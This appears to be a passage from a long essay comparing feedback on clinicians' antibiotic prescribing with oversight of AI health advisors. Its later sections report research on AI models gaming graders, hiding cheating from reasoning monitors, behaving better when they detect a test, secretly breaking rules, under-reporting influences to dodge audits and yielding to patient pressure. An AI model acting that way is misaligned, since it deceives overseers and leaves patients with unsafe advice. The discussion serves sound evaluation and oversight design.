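Training on what doctors prescribed, as Zhao and colleagues did, is equivalent to using a descriptive norm. Like a comparison with the average, it sets a target no better than current practice, but a written principle can set a higher standard than most doctors meet. The trial with surgeons suggests that little would be lost by leaving out the comparison with peers, since the guideline emails worked about as well as those that included it.

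The audit experiment provides only indirect support for this kind of training. Wang's instructions included no text from the auditing standards, so the models must have learned the rules in training. But they could have learned them from textbooks and published standards in their initial training data, without any special training on principles. A proper test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained on the principle and one not, using the same insistent patients.

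The experiment also suggests that a principle is likely to fail where it leaves questions open, since models differed most on questions that the profession's rules didn't settle. For example, "avoid unnecessary antibiotics" leaves open who decides what is necessary. A principle modeled on the auditing rule might be more useful, such as "what other doctors or patients have done is not evidence that this patient needs the drug."

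### Norms that users make up

The Chief Medical Officer's figures came from national prescribing records, and a sceptical GP could have checked them. But an AI advisor can rarely check a patient's claim that "every other doctor prescribes this". Simulated users made similar claims in SycoEval-EM and MedPRESS, and the models often gave in.

A patient's claim that other people were prescribed a drug can be true and still be a poor reason to prescribe it. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for bronchitis, for example, although guidelines advise against it. But an AI advisor shouldn't be instructed to disregard everything a patient says about other people, because some of it can help with diagnosis. If two children in the household have just tested positive for strep throat, a sore throat is more likely to be strep, and that may change whether the patient needs a test. The advisor has to distinguish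 the illnesses other people have from the treatments they received.

False norms can also mislead the models that developers use to check an advisor's work. Guerra and colleagues had six models rate the same answers twice, once with other people's responses hidden and once with them visible. Seeing the responses changed the ratings, but not in the same direction for every model. On the questions about misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when everyone else was right and lower ones when everyone else was wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two others did the reverse. Averaging ratings from several models could therefore hide the problem, because their errors would partly cancel out.

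A developer checking an AI health advisor could have the judge rate each recommendation once with the full conversation and once with only the medical facts. A large difference between the ratings would indicate that the patient's remarks about others had influenced the judge. The judge should also have the correct answer where one exists. The four open models rated known correct answers 3.3 points above known wrong ones on a five-point scale when given the correct answer, but only 1.6 points above when not.

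## How long the effects last

Meeker and colleagues stopped the on-screen messages and emails after 18 months, then tracked the clinicians' prescribing for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports the results for 7,489 visits where guidelines advised against an antibiotic.

| Group | Rate when the interventions ended | Rate a year later | Gap below control at the end | Gap a year later |
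|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

Prescribing rose in all three intervention groups and kept falling in the control group. The gap between the accountable justification group and the control group shrank by four-fifths. The gap for peer comparison shrank by less than half, and peer comparison was the only intervention still significantly better than the control.

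The size of that remaining advantage depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or relative to each group's starting rate. Clinicians in the peer comparison group already prescribed less than the control group before the trial (19.9% against 24.1%), and subtracting that 4.2-point difference leaves an advantage of only 1.3 points. Peer comparison looks better in proportional terms. A year after the emails stopped, its clinicians prescribed at 32% of their starting rate, compared with 44% for the justification group and 49% for the control group. These calculations are rough because the follow-up used a different statistical model from the original trial.

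### Habit, self-image or chance

The researchers suggested two reasons why the effect of peer comparison lasted. Clinicians may quickly notice when an on-screen request disappears, but a missing email is easier to overlook. Peer comparison may also have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves.

Habit, a third possibility, could explain the difference only if the justification group's habit depended on being asked for a justification and lapsed when the requests stopped. Otherwise, a habit of not prescribing antibiotics should have lasted in that group too, since those clinicians had also spent 18 months prescribing very few.

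The self-image explanation suggests that comparison with peers should outlast other kinds of feedback. Zanocco and colleagues' follow-up of surgeons gives it little support, because emails about peers and emails about the guideline did not clearly differ in the year after they stopped. Another programme that used peer comparison also lost much of its benefit. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits to 29 practices whose clinicians had received a lesson and feedback. They prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped. The share of the improvement that they lost was:

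(28.9 − 23.0) ÷ (35.2 − 23.0) = 5.9 ÷ 12.2 = 48%.

There was no control group, so a change in the illnesses going round could account for some of the rise.

Chance may also explain part of the ranking in the trial by Meeker and colleagues. The tests compared each intervention with the control, so a significant result for one intervention and a non-significant result for another doesn't show that the first one's effect lasted longer. Prescribing rose in every intervention group after the interventions stopped, but the data don't explain why the effect of peer comparison lasted best. A better test would randomly withdraw feedback from half of a group of clinicians who had already improved, and ask both halves how they thought about their prescribing.

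Results elsewhere are mixed. *Sustainability of healthcare professionals' adherence to clinical practice guidelines in primary care* reviews six studies of prescribing. In one, COX-2 inhibitors (a type of painkiller) made up 12.1% of the relevant prescriptions in the intervention group 18 months later and 13.1% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. In another, visits from an educator had a small effect that lasted two years.

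### Letters about quetiapine

The longest-lasting effect in these trials came from letters about quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often prescribe for problems it was not approved to treat, such as agitation in people with dementia. In 2018, Adam Sacarny and colleagues reported a trial of the 5,055 primary care prescribers who prescribed the most quetiapine to Medicare patients. Half received three letters saying that they prescribed far more than their peers and that Medicare was reviewing their prescribing. The others received a letter on an unrelated subject. The first group supplied 11.1% fewer days of quetiapine than the second over nine months, and 15.6% fewer over two years.

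A later analysis, *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*, looks at these prescribers' patients with dementia. Across the follow-up, the letters reduced days of quetiapine by 14.8% among patients in the community and by 6.7% among those in nursing homes. Patients in the community do not seem to have obtained the drug elsewhere, since they received 1.3 fewer days of it from their own primary care doctor and 1.5 fewer days in total.

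The type of drug probably explains some of this persistence. Patients often take quetiapine every day for years, so a doctor who stops one patient's prescription in May also prevents use in June and July without making another decision. Refusing an antibiotic prevents only one course, and the doctor has to refuse again when the next patient with a cough arrives. The quetiapine figures could therefore stay low even if the letters had stopped influencing doctors' new decisions. The mention of a Medicare review may also have had a longer effect than the comparison with peers.

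A yearly total of antibiotic prescriptions can hide a fading effect. Physician's Weekly reports that Ontario doctors who received the first letter about treatment length went from an average of 1,000 antibiotic prescriptions to 851 over the next 12 months. The researchers credited the letter with a 4.8% reduction, and the rest of the fall, which was most of it, happened without the letter. That 4.8% could reflect a steady effect all year or a larger one that had disappeared by the summer.

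### A trial of repeated feedback

Sending the feedback again is the obvious remedy if its effects fade. In *Pragmatic randomised trial assessing the impact of peer comparison and therapeutic recommendations*, Carney, Maclure and colleagues (2024) tested a form of repetition on 5,073 family doctors in British Columbia, Canada. They wanted doctors to prescribe nitrofurantoin for simple bladder infections in women, because local bacteria were rarely resistant to it. The researchers had two documents to send: a personal report comparing the doctor's choice of antibiotics with the provincial average, and a summary of the evidence that was the same for everyone.

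| Group | September 2021 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Report and summary | Nothing |
| Repeated | Summary only | Report and summary |
| Control | Nothing | Report and summary |

In the first six months, the report and summary together raised the share of patients who received nitrofurantoin by 4.8 percentage points compared with the control group, and the odds of receiving it by 28% (interval 7% to 52%). The summary alone raised the share by 3.3 points, although the interval for the odds just included no effect. Adding the personal report raised the share by another 1.5 points, which was not significant. For this decision, most of the increase seems to have come from telling doctors which drug to use.

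Repetition could be tested after March, when the repeated group had received the summary twice and the control group once. The ratio between the two groups' changes in odds was 1.03, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.25, which showed no sign that the earlier summary added anything. The data don't support Carney and colleagues' conclusion that repeated messages "appeared to sustain the impact of the intervention", but they don't rule it out either, because the interval also includes the summary's original 17% effect on the odds.

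The design is also limited because no doctor received the personal report twice. Comparing the standard group with the repeated group after March would have come closer to answering the practical question of whether doctors who got one mailing six months earlier drift back toward their earlier prescribing without another.

### Why two reviews disagree about repetition

The two large reviews of feedback appear to conflict. The Cochrane review linked repeated delivery to smaller effects. But the review of antibiotic feedback by Xu and colleagues found that more frequent feedback was more effective, according to *A Systematic Review on Feedback Interventions in Antimicrobial Prescribing*, a summary by the infectious-disease doctor Barry Rittmann.

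Both reviews compare trials that gave feedback once with different trials that gave it repeatedly. This comparison may be confounded, because the factors that led researchers to choose how often to send feedback may also have influenced how well it worked.

Some invented figures show that confounding could produce either result. Suppose that feedback improves an easy decision, such as which antibiotic to choose, by 8 points, and a hard one, such as whether to refuse an antibiotic, by 2 points. Suppose also that repeating it makes no difference at all. If researchers save repeated feedback for hard problems, 80% of the repeated trials might concern hard decisions and only 20% of the single ones:

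repeated: (0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 8) = 3.2 points

single: (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 8) = 6.8 points

Repetition then appears to lower the result by 3.6 points. If the well-funded teams that can afford monthly reports tend to choose easy problems, the shares swap and repetition appears to raise it by 3.6 points.

Cochrane adjusted for starting performance and added measures, whereas Xu and colleagues examined each feature in a separate model without adjusting for the others, and only for the total number of antibiotics. Their trials of repeated feedback ranged from 14 German practices to a Swiss trial with more than 3,000 groups, and the feedback arrived anywhere from every ten days to once a year. A difference between single and repeated feedback across these trials could come from the country, the accompanying training or how many antibiotics doctors prescribed to begin with.

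REDUCE, a British trial, sent doctors monthly electronic feedback and also gave them on-screen advice and leaflets for patients. *Effectiveness and safety of electronically delivered prescribing feedback and decision support* compares the REDUCE results with those of the first Swiss trial, and notes that the Swiss feedback came only every three months and that Swiss doctors already prescribed few antibiotics. Any of these differences could explain why one programme did better, and two trials can't show which one does.

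Cochrane's adjustments make its result slightly more credible on this point, but Xu and colleagues' trials are closer to the decision an antibiotic programme faces. Neither is a good reason to choose a particular schedule. A health system that already sends reports could settle the question at little cost by randomising its doctors to receive them monthly, quarterly or once.

### Instructions that weaken during a conversation

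An instruction in an AI advisor's system prompt works only while it is there, but the model does not forget it over months as a doctor might. If the developer deleted a line about antibiotics, its whole effect would be gone in the next conversation, whereas the clinicians in the justification group lost most of the effect over a year.

A model can gradually stop following an instruction within one conversation, even though the instruction is still in the text it receives. This is called instruction drift. Kenneth Li and colleagues measured it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They gave chatbots instructions, had them talk to each other, and tested during the conversation whether each still followed its own. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably within eight rounds. The researchers attribute this partly to attention, the mechanism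 by which a model weighs earlier text when generating new text. As the conversation grows, the instructions make up a smaller share of the text and tend to receive less attention.

Those models are very old, so the rate at which they drifted is weak evidence about a leading model in late 2026. Newer tests still find problems in long conversations, but these tests usually change something besides length. In MedPRESS, for example, unsafe agreement rose steeply over five turns, but the user also kept pushing back. The instruction's effect may have weakened, the pressure may have built up, or both.

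Models can also do worse in longer conversations when nobody pressures them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, from 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models tasks such as programming and arithmetic, either complete in one message or in pieces over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces. Putting all the pieces into a single message removed most of the loss, so the rewording was not the main cause. The models often committed to an answer too early and then built on it. Patients also tend to describe an illness in pieces, and an advisor that suggests an antibiotic after the first message may keep suggesting it when later details point to a virus.

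A developer could separate drift from pressure by asking for the same unneeded antibiotic at the second turn and at the twentieth, with harmless conversation about diet or sleep in between. If the advisor gives way more often at the twentieth turn, the length of the conversation alone has weakened the instruction. The software could then repeat the instruction just before the model answers a request for treatment. Li and colleagues tried repeating the system prompt as one remedy. Unlike another letter to a doctor, the reminder takes almost no effort to send and is certain to be received, but it gives the model one more instruction to follow.

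### Training that later training undoes

A behaviour that a developer has trained into a model's weights lasts longer. With the same input and settings, the model has the same chance of recommending an antibiotic in December as in January. Its advice can still get worse if the guideline changes.

An earlier behaviour is at risk when someone trains the model again, because nothing in the new training protects behaviours that the new examples don't test. For example, a hospital might train an advisor on its own letters to patients, to give it a friendlier tone, and find that the advisor now grants requests more readily.

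Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this kind of loss in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten deliberately harmful examples removed much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Training it on ordinary, harmless collections of helpful answers also weakened its refusals, though by less. The second result matters more for a health advisor, because the developer would have no reason to suspect the new data.

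*Language Models Resist Alignment*, published in 2025 by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, suggests why this happens so easily. They trained small open models towards one behaviour and then towards its opposite. The models lost the first behaviour quickly, then changed more slowly as they neared how they had behaved before either round of training. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, since pre-training uses far more text than any later stage. Clinicians also slipped back after the trials, but they did so when the intervention stopped, whereas a model reverts only with new training.

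Developers can reduce the loss by mixing examples of the old behaviour into the new training:

total loss = loss on new cases + *λ* × loss on old cases

Here *λ* (lambda) sets how much the old cases count. If *λ* is zero, the training ignores them. If it is higher, a change that improves the model's tone but makes it recommend needless antibiotics raises the total loss, so the training tends to avoid that change. If *λ* is too high, the model learns little that is new. Repetition has a clearer purpose here than in the feedback trials, because the developer can run the same training with and without the old cases and measure what they preserve.

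### When the company replaces the model

Companies replace their models often, and what a developer taught the old model may not carry over to the new one. An add-on trained for one set of weights generally won't work with another. A system prompt is easy to copy to the new model, but its effect may change, as it did between models in MedPRESS.

Newer models were not reliably safer than older ones in SycoEval-EM. A hospital that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume that last year's test results still apply, just as a health system can't assume that a newly hired doctor has read the letters sent to the previous one.

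The hospital can keep its test conversations, including some with patients who do need an antibiotic, and run them on the new model before switching. It should also ask the supplier for a version that won't change, because some companies update a model without changing its name.

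## Monitoring, gaming and being watched

Every result so far depends on someone measuring what clinicians or models do, and the measurement can mislead. Clinicians can change what they record without changing how they treat patients. They can also prescribe more carefully only while someone is watching. AI models can behave in similar ways, so a developer who sees an advisor's scores improve still needs to check whether its advice has improved.

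### Recording a different diagnosis

Feedback on antibiotic prescribing often relies on diagnosis codes, the standard labels that clinicians attach to each visit. If a report counts only antibiotics for bronchitis, a clinician can improve the figure by prescribing fewer or by recording bronchitis less often. Researchers call the second response diagnosis shifting.

In this invented example, a clinic sees 100 patients before feedback begins and 100 with the same illnesses afterwards. In the second group, it records sinusitis for 20 patients given antibiotics, where it would previously have recorded bronchitis.

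| Recorded diagnosis | Antibiotics before | Antibiotics after |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Sinusitis | 36 of 40 (90%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Both | 66 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

The rate for bronchitis halves, but just as many people take antibiotics.

Percival, Dukes and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing*, found signs of this at seven walk-in clinics in Iowa. From November 2021, clinicians received a quarterly link to a dashboard that compared them with their peers on how often they prescribed antibiotics for conditions that never call for them. A list of 555 codes defined these conditions. The study covers 445,349 visits from 2018 to 2023.

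| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a listed diagnosis | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Antibiotics at those visits | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| Antibiotics at all visits | 23.1% | 23.7% |

The clinicians improved on the measure they were shown, while total prescribing rose slightly. Multiplying the first two rows shows that prescriptions under a listed diagnosis fell from 1.2% to 0.7% of all visits, so prescriptions under other diagnoses must have risen from 21.9% to 23.0%.

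In a second analysis, which adjusted for season, the pandemic and differences between patients, total antibiotic use fell by 8% when the feedback began. It then rose by about 1% a month, which would cancel the fall in eight or nine months. Use of the listed codes dropped by 24% at the start and kept falling.

The researchers also interviewed ten of the clinicians. One physician assistant had not changed any treatment and told them, "I've only changed how I play the computer game." But others said the feedback had revealed coding mistakes, so part of the shift may reflect better diagnosis. The study had no control group, so it can't show how large that part was.

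Diagnosis shifting does not always happen. The pilot trial in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* compared the mix of diagnoses before and during the interventions and found no sign of it. *Improving antimicrobial prescribing for upper respiratory infections in the emergency department* also reports no significant trend in three common diagnoses after doctors began receiving peer comparison, but it describes running that check at the control hospitals, where doctors received no feedback and had no reason to shift their diagnoses.

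Percival and colleagues suspect that the way their clinics used the measure encouraged shifting. Only about 35% of the clinicians had attended the lesson on antibiotics, and supervisors discussed the figures with clinicians in performance reviews. Clinicians who missed the lesson therefore had a reason to improve their figures but little help with refusing patients.

### Measures that are harder to game

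The simplest remedy is to ignore the diagnostic label. *Implementing with intention* recommends a measure that combines all the main respiratory diagnoses, whether or not they justify an antibiotic. In the invented clinic, that measure would have stayed at 66%, showing that prescribing had not changed.

But a combined measure counts needless and necessary antibiotics together, as the totals in the Ontario letters did. It is therefore safer to track the combined rate, the narrower rate and how often clinicians record each diagnosis.

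Auditors can also look for the illness in the clinician's notes. In *Decision support during electronic prescription to stem antibiotic overuse*, software flagged a visit if the notes mentioned at least two symptoms of a respiratory infection and the clinician had either recorded a related code or prescribed a cough suppressant. Reviewers then read the notes and made their own diagnoses. This takes far more work than counting codes, and the software found only 73% of patients with these infections. But a clinician who wanted to mislead the reviewers would have to invent symptoms as well as change a code.

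### Prescribing while someone watches

People often behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where early studies of workers seemed to show it.

Mangione-Smith, Elliott and colleagues (2002), in *An Observational Study of Antibiotic Prescribing Behavior and the Hawthorne Effect*, measured the effect of being observed on doctors who treated children with respiratory infections. During one winter, the doctors filled in questionnaires and researchers taped some visits. The researchers later reviewed the medical records of similar, unobserved visits. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in viral cases 29 percentage points less often when they were observed.

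At one of the two sites, the share of children with a bacterial diagnosis was also 29 percentage points lower during the observed visits. Doctors there may have been more willing to call an illness bacterial when unobserved, which would make an antibiotic seem justified. But the observed diagnoses came from a survey and the others from medical records, so the difference in sources could explain some of the gap.

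A control group removes the effect of observation only if that effect is equally strong in both groups. *Feasibility cluster randomised controlled trial of a within-consultation intervention*, a British trial of a way to reduce antibiotics for children with coughs and similar infections, shows what can happen otherwise. Doctors who used the intervention prescribed antibiotics to 25% of the children. The rate was 37% at similar practices in the area a couple of years earlier, but only 16% at the trial's control practices. The researchers blame two problems: the practices had probably recruited different kinds of patients, and doctors in both groups knew about the study. Neither comparison gives a reliable estimate of the intervention's effect.

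Observation can also change how much clinicians use a tool without greatly changing its effect. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* covers health facilities in Tanzania where software guided clinicians through each consultation. Clinicians used the software 95% of the time when a researcher was in the room, compared with 76% in the larger trial this study belonged to. The estimated reduction in antibiotic prescriptions was about 50% under observation, and estimates from the larger trial ranged from 40% to 60%. Observers also saw slightly more antibiotic prescriptions than the clinicians recorded, which is a reason not to rely on self-reported data.

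The effect of being watched may not last. *Antibiotic prescribing and non-prescribing in nursing home residents with signs and symptoms* mentions an earlier study by the same team in which collecting data improved prescribing at first, but the benefit faded. A health system that sees a large improvement in the first months of a monitored programme should wait before crediting the programme with all of it. Using routine records from clinicians who don't know about the study, as in Montoy's trial of opioid defaults, largely avoids the effect of being watched.

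### Checking that fewer prescriptions did no harm

A balancing measure tracks a harm that an improvement elsewhere might cause. For a programme that discourages antibiotics, the obvious one is the number of patients who return with an untreated bacterial infection.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* looked for patients who came back within 30 days with signs of a bacterial respiratory infection. If the patient had not received an antibiotic at the first visit, a physician read the record, without knowing which interventions the clinician had received, and judged whether an antibiotic might have helped. This review matters because a patient with a cold can catch pneumonia two weeks later even if the first doctor made no mistake.

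Serious complications are rare, so a single practice can't detect a small increase in its own figures, and checking for one takes data from many practices. In 2016, Martin Gulliford and colleagues studied 610 British general practices in *Safety of reduced antibiotic prescribing for self limiting respiratory tract infections in primary care*. They estimated that if a practice with 7,000 patients cut the share of respiratory visits that end in an antibiotic by 10%, it might see about one more case of pneumonia a year and one more abscess beside the tonsils every ten years. They found no increase in several more dangerous complications, such as meningitis.

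The study compared practices that already prescribed at different rates, so differences between their patients may have affected the estimates. Counting return visits can also miss harm, because a patient who gets worse may go to another hospital.

The closest equivalent for an AI advisor is to count missed treatment as carefully as needless treatment, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients with chest infections. One useful test is whether the advisor tells a patient with signs of pneumonia to see a doctor.

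### Answers that satisfy the grader

A developer who trains or selects an advisor on a score can face the same problem as the Iowa clinics. If the score penalises recommending antibiotics for bronchitis, an advisor can raise its score by describing the illness as possible pneumonia. This can happen without any intent, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether that is better advice or a more convenient diagnosis. The developer can check for it by comparing how often the advisor gives each diagnosis before and after training, as the pilot trial did with clinicians.

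Human graders only partly solve the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and had people judge the answers within a few minutes. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. On questions about long passages of text, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points. The models are old, but the problem comes from the grading, because graders in a hurry can't reward accuracy they can't see.

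Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found an even closer match to the physician assistant's computer game in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model in training had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems, and another model could often detect this by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid training directly against this kind of monitor, even though the monitor then has no immediate influence on what the model learns.

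### Models that recognise a test

A doctor knows about an observer because someone has asked for consent or placed a recorder on the desk. A model has to infer from its input whether it is being tested, and leading models have become fairly good at this. Joe Needham and colleagues tested this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They measured how often a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and people scored 92%.

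Recognising a test is harmless unless it changes what the model does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the company's safety tests of that model, provides some evidence that it can. In about 13% of conversations run by an automated auditor, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model behaved worse in some cases.

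Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules in secret, and its rate of doing so in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that it broke the rules less when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore be a Hawthorne effect, in which the model behaves better because it thinks it is being watched.

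These models are no longer the strongest, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. None of these studies concerned medical advice, but a strong model might recognise a test like SycoEval-EM, since few real patients press the same request for ten exchanges in a row. The test alone can't show whether a model that refuses every time would be as firm with real patients.

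Mangione-Smith and colleagues compared doctors' observed visits with ordinary medical records. A developer can similarly compare an advisor's test results with a sample of its real conversations, if users consent and their privacy is protected. If the advisor recommends needless antibiotics in 1% of test conversations and 8% of similar real ones, the test underestimates how often this happens in real use. The advisor might have recognized the test, or the patients might have differed, but either would be a reason to distrust the score.

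In the nursing-home study, the effect of being observed faded over time. Running the same test on a model for longer won't make the effect fade, because a model doesn't get used to an observer as a doctor does.

### When the report decides what gets checked

Both the Iowa clinicians and Baker's model influenced what their monitors could see. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where this influence is built into the audit.

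A model answers a question and reports how much each part of the input affected its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor can check the report by changing one part of the input and asking again. Suppose an AI advisor recommends an antibiotic and reports that the patient's fever mattered but a remark about another doctor did not. If the advisor no longer recommends the antibiotic when the auditor removes the remark, the report was wrong.

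Each check takes several extra questions, so the auditor can't check everything. It seems sensible to concentrate on the factors that the model reports as important, but Zhang and colleagues show that this rewards silence. They score a report by its squared distance from the result of the check. With three tests per factor, the average penalty for a checked factor is:

(*r* − *d*)² + *d*(1 − *d*) ÷ 3

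Here *r* is the importance that the model reports, and *d* is how often changing the factor changes the answer. The second part is noise, because three tests give only a rough estimate of *d*. For a factor that changes the answer half the time, an honest report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083. A report of 0 would receive an average penalty of 0.333 if the auditor checked it. But if the auditor never checks factors reported as 0, that report receives no penalty, so the model does better by reporting 0 than by reporting honestly.

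If the auditor checks every factor with the same probability, say 30%, the expected penalty is 0.025 for an honest report and 0.1 for a report of 0. Honesty is now the better strategy because the model can't avoid a check by reporting 0.

The researchers tested this with a synthetic agent, a program that always picks the report with the best expected score. They used data from 4,000 real model answers.

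| How the auditor chose what to check | Factors reported truthfully |
|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | 63% |
| The same, with 10% of checks set aside regardless of the report | About 98% |
| Regardless of the report | 100% |

With proportional checks, the agent reported the other 37% of factors as having no influence when they did. The 63% is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes many factors that had no influence, for which 0 was the correct report. Giving the agent a bonus for every factor it reported did not help, because it then claimed that irrelevant factors had mattered. The 10% floor changed how checks were chosen without requiring more of them.

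The evidence from real models is weaker. Five Qwen and DeepSeek models were told to maximise their reward and then chose between ready-made reports. When the expected reward was listed beside each option, they nearly always hid the factors under proportional checks and told the truth under independent ones. This mostly shows that they could pick the option with the highest listed reward. When they had to work out the rewards themselves, the type of check affected their choices much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their choices moved in the predicted direction.

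Work on faithful reasoning has shown that models also give false reports without any such incentive. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read about John and Helen's job interviews and decided that John was the one who was good at maths. Swapping the genders changed its answer. But it had rated gender as having no importance, so proportional checks would never have examined it.

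The Iowa dashboard had the same weakness, because whether a visit counted depended on the clinician's own diagnosis. A small random sample of all respiratory visits, whatever the diagnosis, would have given clinicians less to gain from changing the diagnosis code.

### The Utah acne pilot

Regulators already have to decide how much to check AI systems that prescribe. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports on an app from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments under three stages of physician review. Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions but not to start new ones, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

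Adults in Utah answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The system then chooses from a list of approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot ends on October 5, 2027, and describes how the review loosens:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
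|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every prescription, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | A weekly sample, after the system has issued the prescriptions |

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, gives a different schedule for the last stage, with review of 10% of prescriptions each month plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. It adds that two physicians independently review each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

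The design is cautious in using fairly safe acne creams and a short list of treatments, and in starting with full review. But a 95% agreement target would still allow physicians to disagree with 25 of 500 prescriptions, and in the second stage patients would already have those prescriptions. Physicians who see the system's choice before making their own may also accept it as a default, which would raise agreement without improving the choice.

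The figures also come from a company with an interest in the result. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires companies in such pilots to send the state quarterly data reports. The state could guard against selective reporting by selecting some of the cases for review itself.

In May 2026, before this pilot began, the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the gradual withdrawal of physicians in Utah's pilots. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns of designs in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". How much that matters depends on how many errors an occasional review would miss.

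### What a sample can reveal

If a share *p* of prescriptions contain an error, the chance that one random prescription is sound is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* prescriptions in a sample are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 20 gives 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%, and a sample of 100 gives 63%.

| Error rate | 20 reviewed | 100 reviewed | 500 reviewed |
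|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |

The number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. Suppose 1% of the acne app's prescriptions contain an error. If the app writes 200 prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample contains 20 and will probably include no errors. If it writes 1,000, a 10% sample contains 100 and has a better-than-even chance of including at least one. A reviewer needs about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

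The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers notice only half, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 100 falls from 63% to 39% when the true error rate is 1%. Reviewers are likely to miss more when almost everything they read is correct, for much the same reason that clinicians stop reading alerts.

Reviewing 20 cases a week gives more than 1,000 in a year, enough to estimate a 1% error rate reasonably well. But patients are exposed to errors in the meantime. If reviewers check a random 10% of cases, about ten errors occur for every one they see. That may be acceptable when the error is prescribing a cream that irritates the skin, but not when it is a wrong dose of an opioid.

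The same arithmetic applies to the pilot's safety target. If serious harm affected one patient in 170, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. Seeing none would therefore be reassuring about common harms but would provide little evidence about rare ones.

Random samples are also an inefficient way to find rare errors, so it makes sense to review suspicious cases as well. As the company describes it, the third stage combines the two, much like the mixed audit rule in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The random sample is especially important if the AI system itself selects which cases to refer to a physician, because no other routine review covers the cases that the system wrongly classifies as safe and in which no one detects a side effect.

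## One model in place of many clinicians

The Chief Medical Officer's letter went only to English practices in the top fifth for antibiotic prescribing, because they had the most to cut. An AI advisor has no comparable group of high prescribers to target, because every conversation runs on a copy of the same weights. Given the same input and settings, each copy is equally likely to recommend a needless antibiotic.

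Clinicians do differ, though less than their raw rates suggest. Turner, van Driel and colleagues (2025), in *Interpractice variability in antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory tract infections*, looked at 5,552 cases of bronchitis that trainee GPs saw in 992 Australian practices. The trainees prescribed an antibiotic in 74% of cases, and the rates at individual practices ran from 0% to 100%. But the average practice contributed fewer than six cases, and a practice with two cases can easily score 0% or 100% by chance. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is a better measure:

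ρ = variation between practices ÷ total variation

It is 0 if all practices are equally likely to prescribe, and 1 if some practices always prescribe and the others never do. For bronchitis it was 0.10, or 0.05 after the researchers adjusted for differences between trainees, patients, consultations and practices. Before adjustment, if we picked two practices at random, a patient's odds of getting an antibiotic would typically be 1.8 times as high at the one that prescribed more.

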